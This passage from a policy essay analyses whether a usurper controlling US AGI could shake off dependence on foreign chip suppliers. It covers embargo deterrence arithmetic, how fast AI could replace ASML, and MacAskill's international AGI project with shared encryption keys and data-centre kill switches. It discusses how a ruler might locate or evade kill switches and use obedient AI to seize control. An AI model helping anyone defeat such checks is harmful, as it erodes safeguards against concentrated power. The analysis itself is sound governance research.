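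Davidson also considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient. He accepts that the United States would have to rediscover everything ASML knows before it could make more chips. But if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the United States would still have more than half of the total and would still outgrow the rest. Other countries would know this and might offer it a deal that avoided the loss. The United States could also reduce its trade gradually, which Davidson considers more plausible. If its output later doubled every year, or even every week, it would soon make up the loss.

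### Whether the leader could absorb the loss

Davidson's reply works if the break in trade hurts everyone equally. Write *σ* for the leader's share of world output, and suppose the break divides its output by *a* and the others' output by *b*. It keeps more than half only if

*σ* / *a* > (1 − *σ*) / *b*.

If the leader starts with 60% of output, it keeps at least half as long as its output shrinks by a factor no more than 1.5 times that of the other countries. If its output falls to a third while theirs falls to two-thirds, its share drops to 43%, and they will then outgrow it. The other countries might lose more than a third of their output, because they would no longer have American AI, chip designs or software. Nobody has estimated both sides' losses for an economy with AGI.

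Total output is also a poor guide to dependence when production needs every one of several inputs. A chip factory with all its machines but no photoresist can't make chips, however rich the country is. At a March 2026 talk reported by Carnegie Mellon University, the historian Chris Miller pointed out that the United States has the largest share of the world's chip industry but relies on Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China for critical links in the supply chain.

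Installed chips would keep running after a cut-off, but without new ones the AI workforce would grow only through better software. If the leader's output in the example above stopped growing at 60 while the others grew as before, they would overtake it in about eight years, or in only ten months if growth were ten times as fast. Davidson treats rapid growth as a reason to accept a temporary loss, because the leader would recover sooner, but it would also have less time to recover before others overtook it. The leader benefits overall only if AI shortens the replacement time by at least as much as it speeds up everyone's growth.

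It also matters who inside the country would bear the loss. American output fell by about a quarter in the Great Depression, and a fall of two-thirds would probably bring down any elected government. A usurper with loyal AI could make the population bear most of the loss, but he would first need enough AI to do without the soldiers and officials who were getting poorer. A cut-off would be most dangerous to him before then.

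Even a country that outgrew the others might not be able to control them. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but nuclear weapons stop the United States from dominating either. Davidson replied that such a large economic lead would probably bring weapons that could eventually overcome this protection. In any case, the most important suppliers for chips (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) have no nuclear weapons of their own.

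### Keeping the technology at home

Davidson himself gives most weight to the objection that technology spreads. Copying is easier than inventing, and American companies would compete to sell their AI abroad. He imagines American AI telling German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have, so the new robots would be in Germany from the start. To prevent this spread, a government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies.

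He thinks a small group that had seized the United States could do this more easily than an elected government, because it would want power more than prosperity and could use obedient AI in government departments and the wider economy to stop any sale it disliked. On this view, a power grab would itself make the United States more likely to outgrow everyone else.

The group would probably have that control, but using it would endanger its own supplies. Supplier states would want access to American AI more than anything else in return for chips, so a ruler who kept his AI at home would give them less reason to continue deliveries. He could offer them an older model, but if they could use it to copy new technology, he would lose what he was trying to protect. Blocking the spread of technology is safest for a ruler who no longer needs foreign parts, so it cannot explain how he stops needing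 them.

### Could AI copy ASML in six months?

One commenter in the same discussion, who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, thought a company with superintelligence (AI far better than any human) could end its dependence on ASML by outbidding ASML for suppliers and building its own machines in less than six months. The commenter thought the company might also steal ASML's data, hire away its staff or buy ASML.

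Davidson expected many months of delay. ASML keeps important data on machines with no internet connection, and much of its knowledge exists only in employees' heads. Its factories also contain many years of its suppliers' output, which no one could reproduce at once, however much they spent. ASML could meanwhile refuse to deal with the leader, wait half a year and work with the runner-up. He conceded that ASML would lose this option if the leader could sabotage its rivals for long enough.

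Neither side offered data, and their estimates differ by months. China's EUV prototype may produce its first working chips between 2028 and 2030, nine to eleven years after the Netherlands first blocked exports. Both sides therefore agree on the more important point, that superintelligence would make replacement many times faster. If they are right, a chip embargo would threaten a ruler most before he has superintelligence.

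### Which steps AI could speed up

Less capable AI would speed up some steps much more than others. The table below divides a ten-year replacement into five steps. The division is invented, and the steps overlap in practice. The last row uses the deterrence formula with the same arbitrary values as before and a stock time of 18 months.

| Step | Years without AI | AI makes design ten times faster | AI also halves every other step |
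|---|---|---|---|
| Design and simulation | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Learning practical skills | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Approving suppliers | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Building factories and tools | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Physical testing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Replacement time | 10 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Expected loss | 24.6 | 16.7 | 7.4 |

A ruler who stood to gain 10 would still hold back if AI only sped up design, because even instant design would leave six years of other work. He would go ahead if AI also halved that time.

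As of 2026, nobody appears to have measured how much AI speeds up replacing a chipmaking machine or chemical that a foreign supplier withholds. The nearest evidence is older and concerns single tasks. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their AI could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California San Diego tested a public version in 2023 and found that older methods often did as well or better. Google objected that the group had skipped the AI's training on earlier chips. Even if Google was right, faster layout would do little to help an American ruler, because American companies already lead in chip design and he would lack the means to make the chips.

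In materials research, a team reported in 2023 that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. A group including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the results and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. AI has improved greatly since both experiments, so they probably understate how well it can now propose a design or a recipe. But better proposals would not resolve the dispute about A-Lab, which was over what the robots had actually made.

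Chip factories also add delays. A wafer can spend about three months in an advanced factory, so four rounds of changing a photoresist and checking the finished chips can take about a year, however quickly AI analyses the results. Engineers can shorten this by testing single steps and trying many recipes at once, and AI could help them choose what to test. Building a factory also takes years. TSMC, which could buy every machine it wanted, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

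AI's effect on the need for practical skill may be the hardest part to predict. AI could watch experienced technicians and coach new ones, which would help a ruler who already had experienced technicians. Robots already carry wafers around chip factories, but there seems to be no independent test of robots that repair the machines. Until robots can do those repairs, people will have to learn them through practice.

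A ruler could also look for a new way of making AI chips that doesn't require huge factories. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers this unlikely in the near term, because new chip manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. Copying a machine that already works should be quicker than developing a new process.

### Needing fewer chips

Better software could reduce the dependence without replacing any supplier. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a ruler who loses 8.2% of his chips a year would have 65% of them left after five years, but each would do 243 times as much. He could then train a system that would originally have needed 158 times his starting computing power.

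That somewhat overstates the ruler's position. The estimates concern training and apply less to running the finished system, and researchers need chips for the experiments that produce better software. A ruler cut off from foreign chips might also lose access to foreign research. His foreign rivals would have similar software and more chips, so better software would help him mainly at home. Suppliers still could not withhold ideas that researchers had already published.

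### Withholding European lithography

Some people who want governments to use this dependence deliberately have suggested that the European Union could halt AI development by banning exports of EUV machines. ASML and Zeiss are both in EU countries, so they argue that nobody can build the next generation of AI without at least tacit European consent. They accept that a ban would stop chip production only gradually.

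"Halt" is still too strong, because existing data centres would keep running throughout and AI companies could go on improving their software.

A ban is also hard to aim at one ruler. Most advanced chips for American companies come from Taiwan, so refusing machines to factories in the United States would do little to an American usurper while TSMC kept supplying him. The EU would need TSMC's cooperation or would have to ban sales to Taiwan and South Korea too, which would punish two democracies for a power grab in a third country. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, notes that Europe, Asia and the United States depend on one another to make advanced AI chips. The EU lacks the authority to order such a ban quickly. Dylan also found that ASML gave the Dutch little influence in Washington.

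*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) suggests that ASML's monopoly may help deter a war over Taiwan. Even if that is right, the monopoly might not deter a leader who removes checks on his power one by one, because suppliers would find this harder to recognise than an invasion.

### An AI project with foreign votes

Supplier states could get a formal share of control before anyone seizes power, instead of relying on the threat of a cut-off. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes this in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A group of mostly democratic countries would develop AGI together and agree not to train the most advanced models anywhere else. One of his main aims is to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

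The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill includes because the chip industry depends on them. Each member's voting power would depend on its ownership share.

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
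| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that follow the project's rules, including non-members | 10% |
| Later investors; companies may invest but not vote | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought describes the idea as giving other countries real influence over a few major decisions while leaving daily control to Washington. Those major decisions include when to release a model and what values it should have. In his draft treaty, MacAskill suggests a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any one country or person, which is the safeguard most relevant to a power grab.

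In MacAskill's main text, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, six must agree, so any four can block it. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could therefore stop the United States from removing the loyalty rule, even though together they own less than 15%.

But the draft treaty mentions only two-thirds of the votes. Under that rule, the four would lose their power to block decisions. The United States would need fewer than 15 percentage points from everyone else, and possibly none. If companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points on offer, and the project left their non-voting shares out of the count, America's 52 points would be two-thirds of the remaining 78. The suppliers therefore get a real check only if the treaty counts founders as well as votes.

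Under either version, the other members could not punish a usurper in Washington by vote, because enforcement is a major decision and they hold at most 48% of the votes without the United States. They would have to rely on two physical safeguards instead.

The project would encrypt its models and divide the key among the founders. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key in a random curve and gives each founder one point on it. With the right type of curve, any six founders can combine their points to recover the key, but five can learn nothing about it. This protects a stored model, but someone who controlled the computers running it might be able to copy it after the founders had unlocked it.

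The second safeguard is a kill switch in every data centre, including the half that would be in the United States. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to it. A working switch would disable the ruler's own accelerators immediately, whereas under an embargo they could keep running for years. But he would control the sites that housed them, and his engineers would look for the switch before he acted. Accidents are also a danger. If any founder could use the switch alone, and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so wrongly, the project would face almost a 9% chance a year of losing its computers.

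In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another posting of the same proposal, MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse kill switches. He suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. An American ruler would then keep the United States' share.

### Why Taiwan is left out

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but MacAskill does not include it as a founder because he wants China to join later and thinks Taiwan's absence would make this more likely. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization. It might get its shares at a lower price in return for its factories.

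Leaving Taiwan out of the founding members would reduce the project's power over Washington. Taiwan has perhaps the strongest hold on American chip supplies, but it would not count towards the four founders needed to block a decision and would have only the votes it could buy. China is not a founder either, since MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept it.

He expects Washington to join partly for money, talent and guaranteed chips, and partly because the other countries could threaten to withhold lithography machines or sell them to China. He thinks governments would consider such threats if they believed AGI was close. He has also become less sure that an international project is desirable and describes the note as unfinished.

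The project could also make a power grab more tempting. MacAskill wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, with half the computers located in the United States. A president who took over those computers would gain more than he could by seizing any single company's.

His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat faced competition from national systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and became a private company in 2001. The United States had joined partly because of the Cold War, which had ended by then. An AI project might likewise last only as long as the United States needed its partners' chips.

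### Making chips at home

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to subsidise chip factories at home to reduce their dependence on Taiwan, which would also improve their bargaining power. They call the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced AI chips a strategic vulnerability, and report that many analysts see at least a 10% chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade. They say an invasion would hurt the West more than China, which spends as much on its chip industry each year as the CHIPS Act, the main US chip subsidy law, provides in total.

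This is sensible for a lawful government worried about an invasion, but anyone who later seized that government would also gain the factories and the bargaining power. Barnett takes the opposite position in *The Closing Window*. He calls the concentration of the chip industry an asset, because governments that wanted to restrain AI would have few factories to watch, and he recommends export controls to keep it concentrated. He is concerned with dangerous AI in general, but his argument also applies to a usurper.

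Suppose, for illustration, that over a decade there is a 10% chance of an invasion that stops Taiwanese chip supplies and a 10% chance of an attempted power grab in the United States. If dependence on Taiwan would prevent one power grab in twenty, keeping it has a 0.5% chance of preventing a power grab, while fully replacing Taiwan with domestic factories has a 10% chance of preventing the loss of chips. Keeping the dependence is therefore worthwhile only if a successful power grab would be more than 20 times as bad as losing Taiwan's chips. That is possible if AI could make a dictatorship permanent, though few finance ministers would base their plans on that possibility.

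The choice is not as stark as this, because American factories would still depend on other foreign suppliers. Governments could also put spare capacity in several allied countries. This would protect all of them if Taiwan's factories stopped, without giving any one ruler control of the whole supply chain.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a threat that does not depend on supplies. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, rivals could sabotage its data centres by hacking or even bombing them. Sabotage would work much faster than an embargo, but it could start a war, and the states able to do it might not care how a ruler had come to power.

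### Threats that speed up replacement

A threat to cut off supplies can deter a ruler only if he knows about it, but he then also learns which supplies to replace. ORF America's *Beyond ASML* draws this lesson from China's EUV prototype and suggests that sustained pressure may have hastened Chinese innovation. The programme began before the pressure, so the prototype is only weak evidence for this.

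The deterrence formula shows how far faster replacement could offset a threat to cut off supplies. Suppose that seizing power now adds 10 percentage points to a ruler's risk of a cut-off, and that his country has one year of stock but needs six years to replace the foreign supply. His expected loss is 3.6. If suppliers announce a firm policy and the added risk rises to 30 points, the expected loss rises to 10.7, enough to outweigh a gain of 10. But if the announcement leads him to prepare, and he cuts the replacement time to about 2.4 years, the expected loss falls back to 3.6. Few countries could replace an advanced chipmaking machine that quickly today, but more could if AI sped up every step of the work.

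MacAskill's project might provoke less of this, because it offers the United States money, talent and secure supplies for as long as it accepts the limits. Every American president would still know what foreigners could do with the kill switches. Supplier states also have limited time to ask for the switches. Forethought warns that their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls further ahead, but the demand may seem reasonable only once governments believe that superintelligence is close.
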